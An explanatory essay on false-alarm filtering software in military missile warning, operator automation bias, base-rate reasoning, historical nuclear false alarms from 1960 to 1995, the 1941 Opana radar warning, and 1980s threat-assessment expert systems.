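# Filtering false alarms by software in military threat assessment, and automation bias in the people who check the alerts

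## How a false-alarm filter works and how it can fail

Military threat assessment means judging whether something that a sensor has detected is an attack. Armed forces do this for aircraft, ships and missiles, and most of what the sensors detect is harmless. A *false alarm* is a warning of a threat that is not there. A *miss* is a real threat that nobody reports or that someone classifies as harmless. Since the 1980s engineers have built or proposed *false-alarm filters*, programs that classify some warnings as false and then remove them, mark them or lower their priority. A filter does this before a person looks at the warnings or while the person is looking. The early filters were *expert systems*, which draw conclusions from facts using if-then rules that human specialists supply. Newer ones use machine learning, in which the software derives its rules from past examples.

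A filter is a *decision-support system* if the software assesses each alert and a person makes the final decision. Such a system can miss a real attack if the software labels it a false alarm and the person accepts the label. Psychologists call the tendency to follow an automated output instead of doing one's own checking *automation bias*. A filter's value depends on how often the software mislabels a real attack, how often the person accepts the wrong label, and how rare real attacks are.

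### From the sensor to the command post

After a series of false alerts in 1979 and 1980, US Senators Hart and Goldwater described the American missile-warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) divides the system into sensors, computers with their communication links, and command posts. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Specialists call this reliance on two different physical effects *dual phenomenology*. It is the system's main protection against mistaking a natural event for a launch.

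*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, breaks the process into steps. An event triggers a sensor, and a satellite relays the signal to its ground station. A computer there interprets the signal, passes its analysis to an operator and generates a message to the command posts. The command posts check that the message really came from the station, while the sensors keep tracking the object and sending updates.

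At some point in this sequence, software has to join detections that presumably belong to one moving object into a *track*. Marsh noted that if a satellite places a launch at one point and a radar places it at another, the display may show two launches instead of one, and that debris can make four or five missiles look like thirty. So a false track can come from a real missile as well as from sunlight on a cloud. The US Space Force now has a filter that targets false missile tracks.

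US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, gave a more recent account of the procedure in an instruction it issued in 2011 and later released in redacted form. Newer rules may have replaced that instruction. Hayes (2026) describes the procedure's three stages in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. *Detection* means distinguishing an event from the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. *Discrimination* means using location, direction and other information to separate events that threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not. *Notification* means sending the result to the command centres. A false-alarm filter belongs to the first two stages.

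Then people assess the result. In the 1980s this happened at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. As Marsh described it, one centre telephoned the sensor sites to confirm the reading, another compared the object with more than 4,000 already in space, a third reported solar activity and a fourth added intelligence. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat in these reports, he brought senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff into a conference. If the threat persisted, a further conference would include the President, but by October 1980 nobody had convened one. The basic arrangement remains in a U.S. Space Force (2022) directive, under which warning units report to Missile Warning Centers and to the NORAD command centre.

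All of this has to fit into the flight time of a missile. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gave a timetable for a Russian attack:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the President and call advisers |
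| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The President deliberates |
| 27–30 | The first warheads explode |

The warning teams have about three minutes between the first detection and their first statement of confidence, which they make before the radars can confirm anything. Marsh assumed a flight time of about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for missiles launched from submarines. Her model leaves the President between 14 and 21 minutes to decide for land-based missiles and between zero and three for submarine missiles, depending on how quickly radar confirms the launch and how long a launch order takes to carry out. The main argument for filters is that they keep staff from spending this very limited time on obvious false alarms.

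### Two errors and one threshold

A warning system that reports every heat source it detects will miss little but overload its crews. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between sensitivity and overload "a continuing problem". By their count, the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. None of these events was an attack. Marsh objected to counting every such conference as a false alarm, since NORAD's staff settled the routine ones before any higher authority had to decide anything. But settling them still took work, which a filter would take over.

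Most filters can be understood as software that scores each warning on such things as the brightness of the plume, the place of launch and the path of the track. The software classifies warnings that score above a *threshold* as real and those below it as false. Raising the threshold rejects more false alarms but also more real warnings, and lowering it does the reverse. The following invented figures assume a million warnings, of which 1,000 are real.

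| Threshold (score out of 100) | Real threats that the filter labels false | False alarms that it lets through | Share of real threats among warnings let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 299,700 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 80 | 80 | 3,996 | 19% |

At the highest threshold, the crews have fewer than 5,000 warnings to read, and nearly one in five is real, but they miss 80 attacks. At the lowest threshold, they miss two attacks and have about 300,000 warnings to read.

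For a given body of evidence, lowering the chance of one error raises the chance of the other. Marsh held that this is always true, which is too strong, because a better sensor, or a second one of a different kind, can reduce both errors at once. Software cannot do this by moving the threshold alone. The 2011 instruction acknowledges a similar limit, saying that the rate of anomalous reports is adjustable but can never be brought to zero.

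The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and the US military has made different choices for different missiles. Shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a region arrive so quickly that regional commanders chose what they call "assured" warning, in which crews report as fast as possible and everyone accepts more false reports. Hayes argued that the policy is the reverse for an attack on the United States itself, because a false report could contribute to a nuclear war. The official terms for regional warning also favour reporting. Reporting a launch that did not occur is a "false report", which the crew must cancel at once, while failing to release a report of a real launch is a "mission failure".

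### Base rates and the cost of a check

The *base rate* is the share of all warnings that are real, before anyone examines a particular one. It has a large effect on what a filter's label means. Write p for the base rate, m for the share of real threats that the filter labels false, and f for the share of false alarms that it lets through. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the share of real threats among the warnings that get through:

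P(real, given that the filter lets it through) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

In the middle row of the table, p is 0.001, m is 0.01 and f is 0.05. The numerator is 0.00099 and the denominator 0.05094, so the answer is about 1.9 per cent. Although this filter catches 99 per cent of real threats and removes 95 per cent of false alarms, about 98 of every 100 warnings it passes on are false. This happens because false alarms outnumber real threats by 999 to 1 before filtering, not because the software is faulty. Even the 5 per cent of false alarms that get through far outnumber the real threats. Crews who work behind such a filter will still see mostly false alarms and may come to respond to them more slowly, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*.

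For the decision to throw warnings away, the pile on the other side of the threshold matters more:

P(real, given that the filter labels it false) = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In the example the filter labels 949,060 warnings false, and ten of them are real, or about one in 95,000. Is it acceptable to discard them? A simple cost rule gives the condition. Discard a warning only if

P(real) × cost of a miss < cost of checking

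where P(real) is the probability that remains after the filter has applied its label. Discarding the pile in the example makes sense only if a miss costs less than 95,000 checks. If one check takes an analyst five minutes, that comes to roughly 7,900 hours, or about four years of one person's work. A missed reconnaissance drone may well cost less than this. A missed nuclear warhead does not, and on these figures nobody should let the software delete nuclear warnings.

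The rule does not always favour showing people every warning, for two reasons. First, besides the analyst's wages, checking a false alarm may delay the crew in examining a real one, and this harm grows when there are more warnings or less time. Second, there is a small risk that someone shown a false alarm will believe it, and at the top of the nuclear chain of command that mistake could do as much harm as missing a real threat.

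The other difficulty is the base rate, which changes with events. According to Hayes, the American crews who process satellite data at Buckley Space Force Base typically see between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, compared with hundreds in a day during recent wars. If the base rate in the example rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance that the same filter's discarded warnings are real rises from one in 95,000 to about one in 9,400. A threshold that satisfies the cost rule in peacetime can therefore violate it in a war. For nuclear attack, there is no good way to estimate the base rate. None of the 147 conferences about possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 involved an actual attack, but that would be likely whether the rate were one in 1,000 or one in a million. The cost rule gives very different answers for these two rates, so whoever sets the threshold relies on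 judgment about international politics as much as on data.

### What happens to a warning that the filter calls false

The simplest design discards any warning the filter labels false before a person sees it. This saves the most time, but every real threat that the filter mislabels is lost, so the loss rate is m. Nobody can find out what m is, because the evidence of the filter's mistakes is deleted too. Some automatic deletion is harmless. The American system sends the same sensor message over a fast line and a slower, sturdier one, and software removes the copy that arrives second. This loses no information as long as the two messages are identical.

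Engineers can instead have the software log each warning it discards. The crew on duty still does not see the warning, but analysts can later review the log, count the mistakes and adjust the threshold. This helps with threats that recur or develop slowly, but a missile with a flight time of half an hour could land before anyone reviews the log.

A filter can also leave the warning on the screen and label it, for example as "probably false", so that the operator is free to disagree. In American regional missile warning, people do this labelling. Missile Warning Center staff give users a worst-case picture of a missile event and identify the information they know to be false. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed something similar for nuclear alerts, an algorithm that would give decision-makers the case that no attack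 is under way. He suggested training it on past false alerts and system failures, but these may not be enough. Missile tests provide plenty of genuine launches for comparison, but there are no examples of a real nuclear missile attack, and an algorithm trained mainly on false alerts could be too likely to label a new alert false.

Finally, the software can rank warnings by priority without removing any. The operator works down the list from the top, and any warnings he does not reach in time are lost as if the software had deleted them. A ranking that does no harm on a quiet night, when he has time to check everything, can therefore have the same effect as discarding warnings during a heavy attack, when the share of real threats is highest.

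### The operator behind the label

When a person reviews the labels, the filter's mistakes are no longer the whole story. Let c be the chance that the operator corrects the label in a case where the filter has called a real threat false. The share of real threats lost in this way is then

m(1 − c)

In the earlier example, the filter mislabels ten of the 1,000 real threats. An operator with c = 0.9 corrects nine and misses one. An operator with c = 0.4 corrects four and misses six. With the same software, the second operator misses six times as many threats, a difference that testing the filter alone would not reveal.

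The formula leaves out real threats that the filter labels correctly but the operator dismisses. If the operator dismisses one in a hundred of the 990 correctly labelled threats, he misses about ten more, as many as the filter mislabelled.

Automation bias lowers c. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, defined it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even against contrary evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks, distinguished two kinds of resulting error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong automated output without checking other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An operator makes this error by accepting the label "false" while a radar shows an incoming missile. In an *omission error*, a person fails to notice a problem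 because the automation did not report it. An operator makes this error by overlooking a launch on the raw sensor display because the filter produced no alert. A filter that discards warnings before anyone sees them makes this error more likely.

An operator has some reason to trust the label. In the example, if he checked every warning marked false, he would find about one real threat in every 95,000 warnings. Long before finding one, he would have come to see checking as a waste of time. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not go away with simple practice. So c may fall as the filter improves. Suppose that engineers halve the number of mislabelled threats from ten to five, and that the operator, now more trusting, drops from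 c = 0.9 to c = 0.4. Losses then rise from one to three. These numbers are also invented, and experiments would be needed to show whether real operators react so strongly, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* argues that a word like "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce the same missed danger and training against excessive trust will not address all of them. This warning seems fair, since a low c describes what the operator does but does not by itself establish why.

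People can also err in the opposite direction through *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than their own judgment. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reported that some people are averse to algorithms and others appreciate them, and that users on the whole make too little use of algorithmic advice. An operator who ignores every label has no automation bias, but he has to examine every warning himself, so the filter saves him no time.

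Even a conscientious operator may have a low c, because he may miss the same threats as the filter. Suppose that he recognises 95 per cent of real threats in tests on ordinary warnings. His miss rate of 5 per cent can be multiplied by the filter's 1 per cent only if he is as likely to recognise the threats the filter mislabels as any others. Together they would then lose one real threat in 2,000. But if six of the ten mislabelled threats have plumes so faint that nobody could tell them from solar glare on the same display, he will miss those six however carefully he looks, and c cannot exceed 0.4. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied this problem in medicine, where a person examines X-ray films for cancer with the help of a computer. They treated reader and computer as one system, whose reliability depends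 on how often both fail on the same cases.

The same reasoning applies to checks between machines. In 1980 the command posts received data directly from the satellites and one type of radar, along with NORAD's analysis of those data. Comparing the two displays can expose a fault in NORAD's computers but not a sensor error, since both displays start from the same signal. The crew needs a different kind of sensor to catch a sensor error, and in Blair's timetable the radars do not detect the missiles until at least ten minutes after launch. The warning teams must give their first statement of confidence at minute four, when they and any filter that assists them have only the infrared data.

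## False nuclear alarms from 1960 to 1995, and a true warning that was dismissed in 1941

The causes of the best-known nuclear false alarms had little in common: the rising moon, test software, a failed chip, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket. In every case people rejected the alarm before anyone launched a weapon. Testing a software filter against these cases means asking whether a rule written beforehand would also have rejected each alarm, and which real attacks the same rule would have rejected.

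### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a US Air Force missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up strong echoes from the moon, and NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the signals were given a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had just entered service and was the first of three. Air Force planners wanted the three radars to alert command posts at least 15 minutes before impact, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*.

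That figure probably measured how well the echoes fitted an incoming raid compared with the other objects the designers had considered, which seem not to have included the moon. It cannot have been the probability of an attack, because that also depends on the base rate of attacks.

How the staff worked this out is less certain. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on the runways while someone telephoned Holmes, an engineer on the project, at home. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, Slemon, an officer at NORAD, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon called off the alert. A Danish chronology, Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, reports that the doubt lasted twenty minutes, which would have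 used up all the warning time the planners had asked for. But the chronology gives the radar a different name and deserves little trust. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on an official history, reports that the staff recognised the error quickly.

Engineers can easily write a rule to filter out radar echoes from the moon, but only if they anticipate the problem. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, while an echo from a missile 5,000 kilometres away comes back in about three hundredths of a second. Software that can recognise the late echoes can discard them at almost no risk, because no missile on its way to America flies anywhere near that far out. A cruder rule that ignored everything in the direction of the moon would leave a small, moving gap in the radar's coverage.

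Slemon's reasoning would make a much worse rule. A rule that rejected every warning of attack while the Soviet leader was in New York would also reject true warnings of an accidental launch, an attack by his rivals in Moscow, or an attack by a leader who expected the Americans to reason this way.

### Test data and a faulty chip, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command post and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memorandum to President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A White House military aide passed on the memorandum in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were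 working normally and showed no attack. A conference of the command posts judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

According to a headline in a later National Security Archive document collection, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. This contradicts both Brown and the NORAD officers who told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Brown and NORAD had an interest in making the recovery look quick, so the six-minute figure may be too low. Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces had been put on higher alert, but Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, reported that the crews of about 1,000 missile silos received an alert. Ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off, but the President was not aboard.

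Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the regular display. Newspapers said a technician had caused the alarm by loading the wrong training tape, and many later accounts repeat this, but the National Security Archive calls that story a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money.

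A filter that scores warnings by their resemblance to an attack would have done badly here, because the test data were designed to resemble one. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had all the signatures of a strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. The rule that worked was to reject a displayed attack if the sensors that should detect it are working and detect nothing. Engineers could have written this rule beforehand without foreseeing the cause of the error.

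A rule that requires sensors to agree would still reject some real attacks, because a working sensor can fail to detect a missile. The more sensors that must agree, the more often this happens. If two sensors each independently detect 90 per cent of real launches, a rule that accepts a detection from either one misses 1 per cent of launches, while a rule that requires both misses 19 per cent. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, an article by two specialists in nuclear warning, describes this problem in the American system for detecting nuclear explosions, where insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome".

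The alarms of 1980 came from a single integrated circuit. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message in the format of an attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The faulty circuit, in the equipment that prepared these messages, randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. It first did so on 28 May, for six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. The next two failures lasted longer. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, lists the numbers of missiles that appeared at the command posts:

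| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Alternate command post | Minutes until the bomber alert ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | None | 33 |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | 17 |

On 3 June, bomber crews were starting their engines within about two minutes. The Pentagon's display stayed blank for the first twelve minutes, then showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real launch would produce, and the posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screen showed no missiles because its data came by another route, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the others. Much of the half hour therefore went on finding the source of the error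 and winding down the alert. One aircraft, the Pacific Command's flying command post, took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The alarm may also have nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but the hour and the rising count fit 3 June 1980 better.

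After 3 June, NORAD's programmers installed an automatic software interrupt to recognise the same fault and stop the false messages. The fault recurred three days later. The interrupt failed to catch it, even though it was written for that one error, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to its backup computer.

A more general consistency rule would have done better, because software could have compared the counts at the command posts and rejected any report of missiles landing before their launch was detected. But a real attack might damage communications and produce equally inconsistent numbers. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come before it, and whether anyone could write a checklist for every situation. Designers of expert systems would face the same difficulty when writing if-then rules.

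Bomber crews followed a simpler rule and started their engines on any warning. Brown defended this rule in a June 1980 memorandum to Carter, published by the National Security Archive, arguing that missiles could otherwise arrive before the bombers escaped. By October, Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data. It can be reasonable to set a low threshold for actions that crews can reverse, such as starting engines, and a much higher one for actions they cannot. Even so, Brown acknowledged that the low threshold risked a cry-wolf effect.

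### How many false alarms there were

The two senators' figures for 1979 and the first half of 1980 add up to 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats. In the same period, officers called four threat assessment conferences, the next level up. Phillips counted five because she included the second chip alarm, on 6 June 1980, but a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm did not reach that level.

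Two of the four conferences concerned the test data and the chip. A third followed on 3 October 1979, when an old radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported that a submarine off the coast had launched a missile. William Odom, the aide who passed on Brown's memorandum, took the call at four in the morning. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the event, Odom had written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made such an object a less likely cause, and that the radar's software should have distinguished a falling object from a missile. Odom's account left the cause of the alarm unknown, but if the senators were right, a filter for this kind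 of false alarm was already in place and failed.

The fourth conference, in March 1980, was about real missiles, which a Soviet submarine crew had fired near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during an exercise. Launches there were not unusual, but one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended after five minutes, when the staff had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A rule that treated launches from this area as training would have prevented the alarm, but it would also have suppressed warnings of a real attack from the same waters.

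The number of false alarms depends on the definition. Marsh counted six at NORAD from 1978 to 1980, far fewer than the conferences about possible threats. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. The number of conferences rose from 1,622 in 1979 to 2,228 in the first half of 1980. Marsh attributed the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it is not proof that the equipment was getting worse.

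*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, blamed the system's problems on poor management and inadequate computers. In 1985 GAO found that false events had continued despite changes that it said cost more than $16 million. It testified that year that the earlier alarms had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater had denied that the United States had come close to starting a nuclear war. Both judgments can be true, since moving bombers to safety is still many steps from sending them to attack.

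### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. His staff checked warnings from satellites that the Soviet Union had added to its warning system that year. The screens showed one American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the probable cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle to make rising missiles stand out against black space. At that moment the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun lay almost in a line, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensor. More launches appeared as other clouds caught the light.

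Soviet ground radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that fly for 30, so during the first 15 minutes of flight, a lack of radar detections was not evidence that the alarm was false. During that time, Petrov could not use the rule that had worked in America in 1979. He had to decide using the satellite data and what he knew about the world.

Accounts of Petrov's reasoning and actions differ. Forden and colleagues stress the number of missiles. Petrov understood that the United States would begin a war only with a massive attack, and five missiles were too few. Sankaran quotes him giving the same reason but also mentioning "a funny feeling in my gut" and his wish not to be responsible for a third world war. In Sankaran's version he reported a false alarm to his superiors, while Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, although the General Staff was apparently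 telephoning him for information. The newness of the satellites would have been another good reason for doubt, but Forden and colleagues mention it only when describing the later investigation, in which Petrov believed that officials blamed him to avoid admitting that they had rushed faulty equipment into service.

These differences matter to anyone who wants to turn his decision into a rule. Software can count missiles, but it cannot apply a gut feeling unless someone finds out what produced it. Fear of starting a war is a judgment about consequences, and in a filter it would raise the threshold for calling any warning real, regardless of the number of missiles.

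A filter that classified a warning as false whenever it showed fewer than some minimum number of missiles would have rejected this alarm. It would also have rejected a small first salvo against the Soviet leadership or its radars, an unauthorised launch by one American crew, and the opening minutes of a large attack whose missiles did not all take off together. The minimum is much safer as a rule for retaliation, because a country can decide never to retaliate against five missiles before they land and still want to know that they are coming.

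Engineers could instead have written software to discard reported launches whenever the sun, missile field and satellite lined up, since they can calculate the sun's position years ahead. This would have stopped the false alarm, but it would also have discarded real launches at times that an enemy could calculate too. The Soviet Union apparently chose a better solution the next year, when it began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic so that at least one of two very different viewing angles would always be free of reflections.

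American satellites used motion to tell missiles from false signals. Software on board removed the slowly changing background and sent to the ground only signals above a threshold, about half of one per cent of the data. A comparison of sweeps ten seconds apart then removed bright spots that had not moved, since a real missile would usually have left its square of about one kilometre by then. This works well against reflections, though it would keep one that jumped from cloud to cloud. The Soviet satellites sent down nearly all their raw data, which gave Soviet engineers a detailed record of natural false signals to learn from. The American method discarded most of this information.

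### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Scientists had fired many rockets from the site, but this one was of an unusual type, and Russian radars could not distinguish it from an American Trident, a submarine-launched missile. The lower stages stayed below the radar's horizon or burned out there. The parts that rose above it had about the speed, height and spacing of a Trident and its discarded first stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone when a Trident would. Forden and colleagues thought the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at such a pattern.

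The rocket crossed the path that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind the Russian radars before the main attack. The alarm was serious because such an attack could begin with a single missile, although by Petrov's reasoning a single missile flying away from Russia should have caused no concern. A rule requiring a minimum number of missiles would have correctly dismissed the 1995 alarm, but it would also have dismissed the single-missile attack that the Russians had most reason to fear.

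President Boris Yeltsin helped assess the warning. He later reported activating Russia's mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, and then ended the alert. A Trident missile fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow in less time.

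Russia never released the official details, so the reasons for ending the alert have to be inferred. Forden and colleagues argued that Russian satellites were watching the missile fields in the United States and had detected no launches, so a blinding shot would have been pointless as the start of an attack from there. This reasoning follows the silent-sensor rule, but it covered only part of the threat. Russia had no satellites watching for submarine launches in the Atlantic or Pacific, and its radars left a gap towards the Pacific. A lack of reports from an area is not evidence of safety if no sensor is watching it. The rule also became less reliable over time, because by 2000 most of the satellites had failed or were drifting, and the rest could watch the American fields for at most 17 hours a day. A filter that still treated a lack of reports from them as evidence of safety would have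 become more dangerous without any change in its software.

A rule to ignore research rockets from this Norwegian site would have a similar weakness. Because the radars have such low resolution, the rule could also filter out a missile launched from a nearby submarine.

### Opana, 1941

On the morning of 7 December 1941 two American privates, George Elliott and Joseph Lockard, were practising with a radar at Opana in Hawaii. As War on the Rocks recounts, more than 50 aircraft appeared on their screen at a distance of 137 miles, the largest group that Lockard had ever seen there. He tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact to headquarters. He was told that the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers, but they belonged to a Japanese force of 353 aircraft on its way to attack Pearl Harbor. Aircraft of the time needed most of an hour to cover that distance, so the warning came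 early enough to be of some use.

A technical filter would have found nothing wrong with the warning. The radar worked, the operators had ruled out a fault, and the contact was too large to ignore. Headquarters made the mistake of attributing a correct observation to a harmless cause. In peacetime that explanation would have been right on nearly any other day. A rule written on 6 December to classify large groups of aircraft as friendly in peacetime would have had an excellent record, but would have failed the next morning. A stricter rule, requiring the number, direction and arrival time to match a flight that headquarters expected, might have prevented the warning from being dismissed. It would also have raised an alarm whenever friendly aircraft flew off course or off schedule.

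Petrov and the headquarters staff in Hawaii both rejected a warning because it did not fit their idea of how a war would begin. Petrov expected hundreds of missiles and saw five. The staff in Hawaii, whose country was at peace, expected friendly aircraft and assumed that these were the ones. Both judgments were reasonable given the evidence available, and neither screen showed anything that could distinguish the false alarm from the real attack.

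## Expert systems for threat assessment in the 1980s

The staff who rejected the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did so mainly because the sensors were working and had detected nothing. During the 1980s, engineers tried to collect reasons like this from military specialists and write them as rules that a computer could apply to every report. Some built working programs, while others published only a design.

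### How a set of rules rejects a warning

An expert system stores its if-then rules separately from facts about the current situation, such as where a satellite has detected a bright source and what the weather is like there. A third part, the inference engine, looks for a rule whose conditions match the stored facts, adds the rule's conclusion as a new fact, then looks for the next match. Programmers call this *forward chaining* because it runs from data to conclusions. Many systems also attach a degree of certainty to each fact and conclusion, and record which facts led to which conclusion so that the user can ask for an explanation.

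The invented rules below would label some satellite warnings of a missile launch as false. Each rule's weight is the specialist's confidence in its conclusion when all its conditions are certain.

| Rule | If | Then | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The angles between sun, cloud and satellite allow a reflection, and high cloud covers the place | A reflection is possible | 0.9 |
| B | A reflection is possible, and the bright source has not moved for 30 seconds | The warning is false | 0.8 |
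| C | A second satellite is working and has a view of the place, but detects nothing there | The warning is false | 0.8 |
| D | The certainty that the warning is false is at least 0.85 | Label it "probably false" and keep it on the screen | – |

Suppose that a satellite reports a bright source over a missile field. The program calculates that the angles allow a reflection (certainty 1.0). A weather report from 40 minutes ago shows high cloud (0.8). The source has not moved (0.9), and a second satellite, which is probably working (0.9), detects nothing. In one common scheme, a conclusion gets the certainty of the rule's weakest condition multiplied by the rule's weight. Rule A then gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, rule B gives 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.58, and rule C gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Rules B and C support the same conclusion, so the program combines their certainties, a and b:

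a + b − ab = 0.58 + 0.72 − (0.58 × 0.72) = 0.88

This is above 0.85, so rule D labels the warning "probably false". If the operator asks why, the program can list the rules it used and the facts that matched them, including the age of the weather report.

Ten seconds later the source moves. The program deletes the fact that the source had not moved, along with any conclusion that depended on it. Only rule C still supports the label, so the certainty drops to 0.72 and the program removes the label.

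Like the 99.9 per cent in the Greenland alarm, 0.88 leaves out the base rate, so it is not the probability that the warning is false. The formula also treats rules B and C as independent evidence, although both may depend on the same cloud. If someone launched a missile beneath that cloud, sunlight on the cloud top could set off the warning while the cloud hid the missile from both satellites. Every rule would apply, and the label would stay on until the missile climbed into view.

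### A warning program for a naval command ship

*Alerting, Explanation, and Knowledge Acquisition for a Naval Threat Assessment Expert System* (Gadbois, 1988) describes part of the Command Action Team (CAT), a working US Navy program of this general kind. Engineers at a Navy laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University built CAT for the watch officer on a command ship. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for it.

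CAT could draw far more conclusions from the ship's data links and its own rules than an officer could read, and he could not switch off the rules that did not interest him. A submarine specialist and an air-strike planner also needed different things from it. Gadbois therefore let users define *alerts*, which are lists of conditions that matter only in combination, while the program was running. His example is two craft of the same category, such as surface ships, each close enough to reach the user's own ship and each on a course that would bring it within 200 nautical miles of that ship.

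CAT divides this alert into eight conditions and compares them one by one with its database of tracks. When two tracks together meet all eight, it displays a warning with the alert's title and the names of the two craft. To explain the warning, it prints each condition followed by the data that satisfied it. If most users found an alert useful, programmers could turn it into a permanent rule, so the officers would gradually add their own expertise to the program.

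In Gadbois's sample printout, the short warning gives no confidence levels. The explanation gives high confidence for the first ship's distance and closest approach, but low confidence for the second ship's. An officer who did not ask for the explanation would have had no sign that half of the supposed pair was doubtful.

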